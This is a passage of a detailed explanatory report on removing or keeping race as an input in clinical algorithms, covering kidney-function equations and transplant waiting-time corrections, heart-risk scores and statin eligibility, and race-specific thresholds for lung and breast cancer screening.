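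Pharmacists have been slower to change than laboratories. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of American pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free eGFR in decisions about medicines. The equations are also less well tested in some of the patients for whom dosing matters most. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that the studies behind the equations typically included no cancer patients.

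### Cystatin C

Cystatin C, another blood marker, greatly reduces the need for a race term. It is a small protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys filter out, so its level also rises as kidney function falls. The 2012 equation based on cystatin C alone does not include race. In the validation data, it underestimated GFR by 0.7 units in non-Black participants and overestimated it by 0.1 in Black participants.

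Cystatin C alone is no more precise than creatinine for an individual patient. Combining the two markers gave the best results, probably because their errors have different causes and partly cancel out. The 2021 equation with both markers and no race term underestimated GFR by 0.1 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 2.9 in the others. In both groups, about 91% of participants had an estimate within 30% of their measured GFR, a higher share than with any of the equations based on creatinine alone. The older two-marker equation had a race coefficient of 1.08, about half the adjustment that creatinine alone seemed to require.

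Race had stood in for an unmeasured influence on creatinine, and a second measurement of the patient made most of the same correction. The argument for a single threshold likewise favors using a feature of the individual over a group average. The two-marker equation would also change existing diagnoses less. Under it, a projected 4.42 million Black adults would have chronic kidney disease, close to the 4.56 million under the old equation, as would 23.72 million adults in other groups.

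Cystatin C tests were not widely used when the new equations came out, and the CKD-EPI group said the tests needed to become faster and cheaper. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation for laboratory medicine recommends more use of cystatin C but still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients, because fewer Black people live in Europe. The 2009 equation is the more accurate one for non-Black Europeans, but if the American results hold in Europe, it underestimates Black Europeans' kidney function by about 7 units.

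### Backdating the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, banned race-based eGFR from its procedures on 27 July 2022 but let transplant programmes use any equation without a race variable. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, the ban did not help Black patients already on the list, because their waiting time still started from the later date the old equations had given them. Time on the list largely decides who gets a kidney, and the usual wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

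The network first planned to let programmes correct these dates voluntarily. In a public comment on OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), the transplant centre at UC San Diego Health supported "restitution of lost waiting time" and wanted the review to be compulsory. The board adopted a compulsory version in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023 (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). Every programme had a year to review its list.

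To recover a patient's waiting time, a programme must document that the patient's eGFR was above 20 with a race-based equation and would have been 20 or below without the race adjustment. The network then starts the waiting time from the date of that blood test. If the 55-year-old Black man had his creatinine of 3.5 in 2020, with a reported eGFR of 21.4, and joined the list in 2022, he can now count his wait from 2020.

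Howell's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024) found that all 230 active programmes had confirmed doing the review. In the first year the network processed 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients. The median gain was 1.7 years, a quarter of the corrected registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. By April 2024, 2,709 of these patients had received a kidney from a deceased donor.

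Most Black candidates gained nothing. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports a finding by Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, that programmes corrected 32% of Black candidates' listings over the first year and that the share varied between centres. Some candidates had never had a result on which the equations disagreed, and others probably had one but could not prove it. To qualify, a 55-year-old man must have had a creatinine between about 3.3 and 3.7 mg/dl on the day of a blood test, and the programme must find the record.

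At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as candidates for a correction. Only 109 gained waiting time. Of the rest, 104 had no suitable laboratory result in the hospital's records, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. Patients often have blood tests at clinics and private laboratories that do not share records with the transplant centre, so the remedy works best for people who already had regular care. According to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), the network's board decided in June 2025 to require programmes, from September, to record which sources they search and tell patients the outcome.

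### Did more Black patients get kidneys?

The largest evaluation appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 adults on the waiting list, 56,344 of them Black, using data from January 2022 to June 2025. By then the network had made about 21,000 corrections, totaling 51,061 years of waiting time. HCPLive reports that the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0) when the policy took effect, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate among all other candidates did not change significantly when the policy took effect (interval −1.8 to 0.7), then declined at the same pace.

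The study uses an interrupted time series. The researchers fit one line to the monthly rates before the policy and another to the rates after it, and the jump between the two lines is the estimated effect. This method removes any steady trend already under way, which a plain before-and-after comparison does not. But it also attributes to the policy anything else that changed at about the same time. There was only one year of data before the policy, and the ban on race-based eGFR came in the middle of it. The corrections also came in gradually. Howell counted 98 in January 2023 and 2,320 in June, so a single jump in January simplifies a rise that must have built up over months.

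A separate analysis supports the main result. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, followed 166,099 candidates for 14 months on either side of the policy. They adjusted for age, diagnosis, insurance, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list fell over time for both groups, with no apparent difference between them after the policy.

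The network's *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. The later period also includes the backdating, so the choice of comparison group matters.

| Group | Transplants before | Transplants after | Change | Chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
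| Black | 13,993 | 16,488 | +18% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| White | 20,998 | 21,843 | +4% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Hispanic | 9,695 | 10,903 | +12% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Asian | 3,621 | 4,144 | +14% | 18.0% | 21.3% |

Black candidates' chance of getting a kidney within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points, but so did Asian candidates', although neither policy was meant to help Asian candidates. The change in how Black patients qualified is easier to link to the new rules. The share of Black patients who qualified only because they had started dialysis fell from 63% to 52%. Among Black recipients, the share who had a transplant before they needed dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

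Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, a patient charity, attributes the later levelling-off to the end of a one-time correction of waiting times in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. That is plausible, because a correction moves a patient up the queue only once. However, rates fell just as fast among candidates who had received no corrections, so part of the cause must have affected everybody. The parallel decline also implies that Black candidates kept most of their relative gain until at least June 2025.

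None of these studies shows that the policy helps patients live longer. It probably does for people who avoid years of dialysis, but this will take longer to measure.

### A queue that moves for some and not for others

A correction that moves a Black patient up the waiting list moves down someone else who had no part in designing the old equation. Garimella replies that transplants for other groups did not fall. This is true of the totals in Li's report, which rose for every large group after the change. But transplants were rising overall, and other groups might have received even more without the corrections. If Black recipients had kept their earlier share of 28.4%, they would have received about 980 fewer transplants over the two years. Part of that difference comes from the larger share of Black patients among people joining the list.

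Khazanchi and colleagues reported an extra 5.3 transplants per 1,000 among 56,344 Black candidates, or about 300 in total. As a rough check, if all of these would otherwise have gone to the 124,970 other candidates, that group's rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, which is outside the reported interval of 1.8 fewer to 0.7 more. With the lowest plausible gain for Black candidates, 3.5 per 1,000, the expected loss is 1.6, which is inside the interval. The data are therefore consistent with a small loss for other candidates, and some loss is unavoidable when the supply of kidneys is fixed.

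A better reply is that some patients do lose priority, but justifiably. Waiting time is supposed to reflect when a patient became eligible, and for years the network calculated that date for Black patients with an equation it has since banned. Some people were ahead in the queue only because of that calculation, so moving them back restores the order the rule was meant to produce. On this view, the correction differs from favoring Black patients over others with equal claims, which would need a separate justification.

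How much this defence justifies depends on how wrong the old dates were. On the validation data, Black patients reached an eGFR of 20 under the old equation when their real GFR was about 19, so an exact correction would often be shorter than the one the network grants. The backdating also corrects for more than the equation's effect. A non-Black patient whose eGFR fell to 20 before registration, and who was not yet on dialysis, accrues waiting time only from the day of registration, as Li explains, whereas a corrected Black patient accrues it from the blood test. If a Black patient joined the list late because a doctor referred them late, the correction also includes the time lost to that delay.

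Other facts suggest too little compensation. Patients who died waiting, lacked records or never reached a transplant centre got nothing. Obayemi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70,000 Black Americans could benefit from the change in equation, more than three times the number of corrections. The coefficient was also only one barrier. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, finds that Black patients have 20% lower odds than White patients of joining a waiting list and 60% lower odds of receiving a kidney from a living donor. Waiting time plays no part in most living-donor transplants.

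The remedy also relies on race, the category that the network removed from the equation. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains that only candidates registered as Black or African American can have their waiting time corrected, so a programme would not assess someone registered as White. A patient of mixed ancestry might be registered under another race even though a laboratory had given them the higher estimate. The network could avoid this by checking the record of the calculation and correcting the date of anyone whose doctors had used the higher value. It could go further and start everyone's waiting time at their first recorded eGFR of 20 or below, which would also help late-referred patients of every race. That rule would still favour people who had regular blood tests, and it would move back some of the Black patients whom the current policy has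 moved forward.

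## Race as an input to heart-risk scores

Doctors can check an estimate of kidney function by measuring it directly, but they cannot check a heart-risk score this way because it predicts an event that may happen years later. Including race in the kidney equations made Black patients' results look healthier, whereas including it in the heart-risk equations that American doctors used from 2013 usually raised Black patients' estimated risk and so qualified more of them for preventive drugs. Removing race from the heart-risk score therefore takes treatment recommendations away from some Black patients.

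### The Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT

The Framingham Risk Score, one of the earliest American heart-risk calculators, did not include race. Coots and colleagues recount that it predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black people but left out heart failure, which is more common among them. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association adopted the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. The four equations, for Black women, White women, Black men and White men, each weight age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes differently. For patients of other races, doctors generally used the equations for White people.

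Because the weights differ, the effect of race varies with a patient's other results rather than acting as a single multiplier. One example is a 55-year-old non-smoker without diabetes who has total cholesterol of 213 mg/dl, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120. A woman with these results has a risk of 3.0% if she is Black and 2.1% if she is White, and a man has 6.1% or 5.3%. The order reverses for some patients, such as a 60-year-old man with total cholesterol of 200, the same HDL and a blood pressure of 130, whose risk is 8.4% if he is Black and 8.8% if he is White.

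Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) report in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* that the equations came to overestimate Americans' risk by 40% to 80%. Likely reasons are a fall in smoking and better medical care since the original studies. In 2023 an American Heart Association group released a replacement called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs). It drops race, adds kidney function and body mass index, and covers ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 79. It can also predict heart failure and estimate risk over 30 years. An optional version uses the patient's postcode to look up how deprived the neighbourhood is.

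### The new equations with the old cut-offs

In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of switching to PREVENT while keeping the existing cut-offs. They applied both sets of equations to 7,765 people in a national health survey. Average predicted risk among people aged 40 to 79 fell from 9.0% to 4.6% under PREVENT. The number of Americans taking statins or recommended to take them would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, and the number for blood-pressure drugs would fall by 2.6 million. In all, 15.8 million people would lose at least one recommendation.

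Among people who were not taking statins and had no other reason to, the number eligible fell by about three quarters, from 19.3 million to 5.0 million. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reported a 78% fall among primary care patients at Vanderbilt.

Diao and colleagues projected 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years, 77,000 of them from lost statin treatment. Only about 40% of people for whom guidelines recommend statins take them, so 14.3 million lost recommendations mean about 5.8 million fewer people on the drugs. The typical person losing eligibility has a ten-year risk of 5.3%, and statins prevent about a quarter of events, so the lost treatment leads to about 77,000 extra events (5.8 million × 5.3% × 25%). The researchers also projected 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, a side effect of statins. Although Black adults lost eligibility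 more often than White adults, the extra events affected similar shares of both groups (0.062% and 0.065%).

Whether these people would be worse off depends on where the threshold should be. If the benefits and burdens of statins balance at a real risk of 7.5%, a person at 5.3% is better off without them, even though some people at that risk will have cardiovascular events. If they balance at 3%, the same person would miss a worthwhile treatment by going without statins. Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?* reports Diao's argument that changing the equation without reconsidering the threshold could alter the care of millions.

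### The cut-offs in current guidelines

Both of the main American guidelines now use PREVENT, with lower cut-offs. For people with mildly raised blood pressure (130–139 over 80–89), the 2025 guideline recommends drugs once their ten-year risk of all cardiovascular disease reaches 7.5% (Eaton 2025, *Top Things to Know*). The earlier cut-off was 10% on the Pooled Cohort Equations. The two cut-offs are not directly comparable, because the new risk includes heart failure.

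The March 2026 cholesterol guideline replaced the 2018 version. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* sets out the new guideline's rules for people who have never had a heart attack or stroke and do not have very high cholesterol.

| Ten-year risk with PREVENT | Advice on statins |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if 30-year risk is at least 10% or LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dl |
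| 3% to under 5% | Consider after discussion with the patient |
| 5% to under 10% | Start |
| 10% or more | Start at high intensity |

*Dyslipidemia 2026* (Guideline Central, 2026) reports that PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, and that statins brought a net benefit in trials at event rates of 3% or more. The benefit near that level is modest, since statins lower ten-year risk by less than 2 percentage points for people whose risk is between 3% and 5% (HCPLive, 2025).

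Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, separated the effect of the equation from that of the cut-off. Counting only the guideline's firm recommendations, changing to PREVENT removed 10.4 million people and lowering the cut-off to 5% brought back 7.4 million. If doctors also follow the weaker recommendations, the total rises by 20.8 million, mainly because of the new 30-year criterion. The table compares these results with the 2024 projection, showing the percentage-point change in the share of adults who take statins or are recommended them.

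| Group | PREVENT with the old 7.5% cut-off | 2026 guideline, firm recommendations | 2026 guideline, weaker recommendations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −9.9 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −8.0 | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −5.1 | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −6.6 | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Women | −4.5 | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −10.9 | −4.0 | +11.7 |

Black adults do worst among the racial groups in every column. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because race was removed, and they worry because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than White Americans and already receive statins less often than guidelines advise. Other estimates of the overall increase in the share of eligible adults are somewhat larger, at about 15 percentage points in both Spitz and colleagues' study and the study described in the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded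 Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026).

The blood-pressure guideline changed much less. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting Thresholds* that 36.4% of adults qualified for treatment under the old rules and 36.6% under the new ones, and that the pattern was stable across racial groups.

### The same score and different real risks

Eligibility counts do not show whether PREVENT is fair to Black patients, because the old equations may have made too many people eligible for treatment. A better test is to compare predicted risk with what happened to people. The 2024 paper by Diao and colleagues cites calibration slopes from PREVENT's validation data. A slope is the rise in observed risk for each one-point rise in predicted risk, so a slope above 1 means the score underestimates differences in risk. PREVENT had a slope of 1.26 for Black adults and 1.06 for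 White adults, compared with 0.56 and 0.52 for the old equations.

If observed risk is near zero when predicted risk is near zero, multiplying a cut-off by the slope gives the approximate real risk at that cut-off.

| Rule | Real risk at the cut-off, Black adults | Real risk at the cut-off, White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Old equations, 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| PREVENT, 5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
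| PREVENT, 3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The old equations overestimated risk by nearly the same factor in both groups, so a single score cut-off corresponded to nearly the same real risk in each. PREVENT is more accurate on average, but at the same score, Black patients have a higher real risk than White patients. To treat both groups at a real risk of 5.3%, doctors would need a PREVENT cut-off of about 4.2% for Black patients and 5% for White patients, which would bring race back into the rule through the cut-offs instead of the score's inputs.

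These figures are rough, and the people in the validation data may not represent the country. PREVENT's developers consider it suitably calibrated for Black adults. The error in race-free kidney estimates may also narrow the gap slightly, because underestimating a patient's kidney function tends to raise the predicted heart risk.

### The argument that leaving race out harms patients

The economist Charles Manski argues that removing race discards useful information. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), he concludes that race-free risk assessment "would harm patients of all races". He assumes that race adds information about risk beyond the other inputs, that the estimates are accurate for each race, and that doctors use them to choose the best treatment for each patient.

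Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk, and 15% of the patients with a certain age, cholesterol and blood pressure are Black. The Black patients' real risk is 6%, and the White patients' is 4%. A score that includes race leads doctors to treat only the Black patients. A score without race gives everyone the average risk, 4.3%, so nobody is treated, including the Black patients who would benefit. Among older patients, the real risks might be 7% and 4.8%. The average is then 5.1%, so doctors treat everyone, including White patients who can expect a small loss. Leaving out race can therefore harm people in both groups. The score is usually less accurate for minorities, because the average is closest to the risk of the largest group.

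According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Manski and co-authors have questioned several common objections to this view, including that race is a social concept and that nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness. Neither objection is decisive for prediction; a postcode, for example, is not biological either, but it helps predict heart disease.

### How much race changes decisions

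*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) finds that race improves risk prediction but that the improvement often matters little. Sharad Goel, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the work on a single risk threshold. The study took the Pooled Cohort Equations as the true risks and compared them with a race-free version, which averaged each person's predictions across races, weighted by how common each race is among people with the same other risk factors. The race-free version clearly underestimated Black people's risk, but at the 7.5% statin cut-off, 98% of people received the same recommendation from both versions.

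The researchers measured net benefit in units equal to the benefit of treating one true case. Compared with treating nobody, the race-free score provided 388 units per 10,000 people. Using race added another 2.0 units, or about half a percent. The gain from using race was largest for Black people. Gains were also small in the study's two cancer examples, and no racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

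This is because, in these units, treating a patient whose real risk is r brings an expected gain of r − t, where t is the threshold. An error in the score matters only if it moves the patient across t, and the loss is then the distance between r and t. The published numbers fit this. If 2% of people get a different recommendation, 200 in every 10,000 share a gain of 2.0 units, or 0.01 each, so their real risk must be about one percentage point from the threshold on average, for example 6.5% or 8.5%. A larger error moves more people across the threshold and leaves them further from it, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the error, and halving the error would cut the loss to about a quarter.

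PREVENT's calibration gap leads to a similar result. Suppose the benefits and burdens of treatment balance at a 5% risk. Black patients with PREVENT scores from 4% to 5% have actual risks from 5% to 6.3%, yet they don't get the firm recommendation for a statin. Treating 100 of them would prevent about 1.4 heart attacks or strokes in ten years. The 5% threshold implies that the burden of treating 100 people is as bad as 1.25 events, so leaving these patients untreated causes a net loss equivalent to 0.16 events per 100. Many of them can still get a statin after a discussion with their doctor.

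However, even a loss of 2.0 units per 10,000 adults would add up to 20,000 units among 100 million adults. The calculation also assumes that the cut-off is at the true point of indifference. If the cut-off is too high for everyone, patients just below it lose much more.

Scarcity changes the result most. When Coots and colleagues assumed that only people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the total, could get statins, using race brought Black patients about 80 more units per 10,000 than the 533 they got under the race-free score. Patients just below that line would have gained a lot from treatment, so mistakes about who is above it do a lot of harm. Statins are cheap and plentiful, but the same reasoning applies to scarce resources such as donor kidneys and intensive-care beds.

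### When a group average is wrong for the person

Manski's argument requires accurate estimates, but a race term gives everyone in a category the same correction. Suppose a score without race underestimates risk by 4 points for the half of Black patients who live in deprived areas and is accurate for the other half. It then underestimates Black patients' risk by 2 points on average. Adding 2 points for every Black patient halves the error for the first group but makes predictions for the second group 2 points too high. Including race can therefore worsen predictions for some people in the category.

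Small samples can also cause errors, which may have happened when Foryciarz and colleagues corrected their statin score for Black men. Biased records can too, because when diagnoses are missed in one group, a model with a race term predicts a lower risk for everyone in that group.

The usual categories may also be too broad. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* examines 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, where patients could give a specific background, such as Korean or Cape Verdean, as well as a broad category. The researchers tested five risk scores for three outcomes (admission, death or intensive care, and return within 72 hours) across 26 specific groups. Performance often varied more within a broad category than between categories. For instance, the hospital counted Brazilian patients as White, but models predicted all three outcomes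 less accurately for them than for White patients as a whole.

Finer categories alone would not solve the problem. In the Boston data, 83% of Black patients and 92% of White patients gave only the broad category, and some specific groups were tiny, such as the 250 Cuban patients. A separate correction for each group would be based on few cases and could be less accurate than no correction.

American cholesterol guidance now handles ancestry outside the equation. Its list of "risk enhancers" includes South Asian and Filipino ancestry, which are narrower groups than "Asian", according to the table in Guideline Central. Doctors weigh these factors when a score is borderline and extra information can change the decision. However, a doctor who adds an unspecified amount for ancestry may be less consistent than an equation that adds a known amount.

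### The argument for measuring causes directly

In 2020 Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones listed algorithms across many fields of medicine that adjusted for race. They called for scrutiny of every one, because such algorithms might perpetuate or amplify racial inequities. Also in 2020, Cerdeña, Plaisimé and Tsai argued for replacing "race-based" medicine with "race-conscious" medicine, which accounts for the effects of racism on health without treating race as a biological trait.

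On this view, race stands in for possible causes of heart attacks, such as poverty, poor access to care and discrimination, but is not itself a cause. Researchers can measure many of these factors directly, and those measurements describe a patient better than a racial category does. Including race in a score also treats the results of past inequality as a feature of the patient, which may lead doctors and patients to believe in biological differences that do not exist. PREVENT's developers removed race partly because it is an imprecise proxy for genes, behaviour and the effects of racism.

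The kidney case supports the claim about direct measurement, since a second blood marker provided most of what the race coefficient had contributed. Researchers have not yet found an equivalent for heart risk. PREVENT's extra inputs leave a gap between Black and White adults, and its deprivation index describes a person's neighbourhood, which may not match their own circumstances. Spitz and colleagues could not test the index on their national survey because the public data do not include it.

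Some critics add that when the cause of a racial difference is unknown, doctors should prefer the practice that may reduce inequities. This principle favours removing race for kidney transplants but keeping it for statins, because Black adults lose the most statin recommendations when race is removed. The principle therefore depends on who benefits and does not support a general ban on race as an input.

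The harm of racial categories in medicine is also hard to weigh against lost accuracy, because neither side has measured that harm. Coots and colleagues call the harms of stigma and of beliefs about biological difference an open question. *What is the general Welfare?* similarly says that patients' willingness to give up some accuracy to reduce disparities is unknown.

### Models that can infer race

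Removing race from a model's inputs also does not guarantee that the model ignores it. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) describes how researchers have trained models to predict a patient's race from clinical notes and from medical images. Obvious proxies such as body mass index, breast density and the diseases present did not explain how the image models did this. The models could recognise race in images of every body part the researchers tried.

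A model that can detect a patient's race does not necessarily use it when predicting something else. *Write It Like You See It* (2022), though, links detectable differences by race in written notes to differences in the treatment that models recommend. Notes may record how a doctor saw a patient as well as how ill the patient was, so a model could pick up the doctor's bias along with the medical facts.

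If a developer deletes the race field from a model that reads scans or whole records, the model may still use race but give doctors no way to see how. This risk is smaller for PREVENT, which has only a few inputs that anyone can inspect. To check for the problem, the developer needs the patients' recorded race, at least for testing, and can then compare calibration and recommendations across groups.

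### Using race under stated conditions

The 2024 GUIDE statement, written by an expert panel for developers and users of clinical prediction models, takes a middle position. The panel agreed that race is a social construct but held that it can be a legitimate predictor where it carries information about the outcome, because prediction and causal explanation are different goals. It asked developers to be open about using race, check how well a model works in each subgroup, and compare the trade-offs of versions with and without race. The panel also treated decisions shared between doctor and patient differently from the rationing of scarce care.

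Three conditions should hold before a risk score uses race. Race should improve predictions even after the model includes the causes that can be measured, and the recorded outcome should be reliable in every group. The improvement should also change enough decisions, by enough, to justify the drawbacks of using race. PREVENT's calibration gap suggests that race could meet the first condition for Black adults. It is less likely to meet the third, because patients and doctors make statin decisions together, the drugs are plentiful, and patients near the threshold have little to lose whether or not they take one.

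For those patients, a direct test may be better than either version of the score. The 2026 guideline advises doctors who are unsure about treatment to consider a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, which shows disease in the individual patient. Diao and colleagues suggest using these scans, and discussing other risk factors, to make sure that Black patients who need statins still get them. Scans only help patients who can get them, so a hospital that relies on them should check whether Black patients near the threshold are scanned as often as others.

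## Race and the threshold for cancer screening

Doctors deciding whether to prescribe statins start from an estimate of the patient's risk, but most cancer screening programmes use a simpler cut-off. It may be an age, such as 40 for mammograms, an exposure, such as smoking a pack a day for 20 years, or a level in the blood, such as 3 nanograms per millilitre of prostate-specific antigen. Each cut-off is meant to mark the point where screening begins to do more good than harm. If women in one group reach a given chance of dying from breast cancer at 42 and women in another reach it at 51, a common starting age means that the two groups start screening at different levels of risk.

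Cancer screening is the strongest case for thresholds that differ by race, because groups can differ in how often people get a cancer, how early it starts, how fast it grows and how much early treatment helps. If a cancer starts earlier in one group, a single risk threshold already implies an earlier screening age for that group. If early treatment helps one group more, the risk threshold itself should be lower for that group, as in the invented example where a true case gained 14 units instead of 9.

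Screening also causes overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient. The patient suffers anxiety, and often treatment, for no benefit. Nobody can tell afterwards which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers can only estimate their number. A group that is screened more will also have more overdiagnosis.

### Lung cancer and the pack-year

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on prevention, recommends yearly low-dose CT scans to screen for lung cancer in people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year is one pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so half a pack a day for 40 years is 20 pack-years. Until 2021, the minimums were age 55 and 30 pack-years.

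Potter, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Pack-Year Smoking History*, tested the current rule on 49,703 people from the southern United States who had smoked, two-thirds of them Black. During follow-up, 1,336 Black and 804 White participants developed lung cancer. Under the rule, 74.0% of these White patients would have been eligible for screening, but only 57.6% of the Black patients. Both groups had smoked for similar lengths of time (medians of 43 years for Black patients and 45 for White patients), but Black patients had smoked 12 cigarettes a day and White patients 20. Pack-years weight the number of cigarettes and the number of years equally, although the years matter more for lung cancer.

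Black smokers are less likely than White smokers to qualify for lung cancer screening, even though their risk is higher. In *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of people from several ethnic groups, 21.4% of African American and 30.2% of White participants with a smoking history qualified under the 2021 rule. Within six years, 2.2% of the African American group and 1.5% of the White group developed lung cancer. The rule made 9.5 African American participants eligible for each cancer in their group, compared with 20.3 White participants for each cancer in theirs.

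One remedy is a race-specific cut-off. When the minimum was still 30 pack-years, Aldrich and colleagues proposed 20 for African Americans and 30 for White Americans, which narrowed the gap in sensitivity. Lowering the starting age to 50 for African Americans would have narrowed it further. The task force instead relaxed the rule for everyone. In another American cohort, *Analysis of Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening by Race* found that this raised eligibility from 19.2% to 28.8% among Black participants and from 27.2% to 34.6% among White participants, narrowing the gap only from about 8 to 6 percentage points.

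Potter and colleagues suggest replacing the 20 pack-year threshold with 20 years of smoking, regardless of how many cigarettes a person smoked. Sensitivity then rises to 85.3% for Black patients and 82.0% for White patients, without using race. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not develop lung cancer but would qualify for screening, also rises, from 36% to 71% for Black participants and from 50% to 62% for White participants.

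By a rough estimate from their figures, about 3 of every 100 Black participants added by the new rule developed lung cancer, compared with about 6 of every 100 who already qualified and 2 of every 100 who would still be excluded. The added group's risk is therefore closer to that of the people still excluded. Potter and colleagues reply that many in the added group will develop cancer later, and that people who smoke lightly for decades are nearly 12 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people who never smoked. Whether a scan is worthwhile for them depends on their absolute risk, which a 20-year cut-off barely measures.

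A risk model can combine years of smoking, cigarettes smoked, age and other facts. In *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, Young, Katki and colleagues (2025) used a model that estimates how many days of life a person would gain from three yearly scans. They applied it to a national survey representing 44 million Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. The table shows the results of a single threshold of 16.2 days, which American chest physicians recommend, and the thresholds that would make the groups equal.

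| | African American | White | Asian American | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible with one threshold of 16.2 days | 27% | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| Share of the group's possible gain in life that this achieves | 60% | 54% | 35% | 26% |
| Threshold that makes 36% of the group eligible | 12.4 days | 9.5 days | 5.6 days | 5.2 days |
| Threshold that achieves 65% of the possible gain | 13.8 days | 12.6 days | 7.3 days | 6.5 days |

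Under a single threshold on expected benefit, African Americans qualify for screening more often than any other group. Equalizing eligibility rates would therefore require a higher threshold for African American smokers, who would need an expected gain of 12.4 days to qualify, compared with 5.2 days for Hispanic smokers. This is the opposite of what Aldrich and colleagues proposed. Using a model of lung cancer risk, Coots and colleagues similarly found that equalizing screening rates would require raising the threshold from 2% to about 2.6% for Black patients and lowering it to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic patients. The pack-year rule disadvantages Black smokers because it measures their risk poorly, so the better remedy is to measure risk accurately and keep one threshold.

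Who gets screened still depends on whether a model predicts life gained or lung cancer risk. Suppose a scan is equally likely to save two smokers' lives, but one would then be expected to live another 15 years and the other 12. A model that predicts life gained scores the second person a fifth lower. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of poverty and where they live. Coots and colleagues report concern that such models therefore make people less likely to be screened because they are disadvantaged. A model that predicts lung cancer risk avoids that problem, but it may recommend scans for people too ill to benefit.

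None of these rules does much if few people have scans. Potter and colleagues put uptake in 2022 at under 5% of eligible Americans.

### Starting ages for mammograms

Black women in the United States are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer, although they are slightly less likely to get it. They more often have fast-growing "triple-negative" tumours, which do not respond to hormone treatment, and they tend to be diagnosed later and receive worse care.

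Chen, Kharazmi and Fallah used this difference to calculate starting ages for screening in a 2023 analysis of about 415,000 American breast cancer deaths. They set one threshold for all groups, 0.33%, which was the average woman's risk of dying from breast cancer in the ten years after she turns 50. Black women reached that ten-year risk at 42, White women at 51, Hispanic women at 57 and Asian women at 61.

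A risk of death is only a rough guide to the benefit of screening, since a mammogram cannot prevent a death that results from poor treatment. In 2021, Chapman and colleagues simulated women's screening, diagnosis and treatment to account for this. In the simulation, starting screening ten years earlier for Black women than for White women reduced the gap in mortality by 57%, and the years of life gained per mammogram were about the same in both groups. But the best schedule depended on how well treatment worked. The less effective the researchers assumed treatment to be for Black women, the more screening these women could have at the same ratio of harms to benefits as White women. Part of the case for starting earlier may therefore come from unequal care, and better treatment would weaken it.

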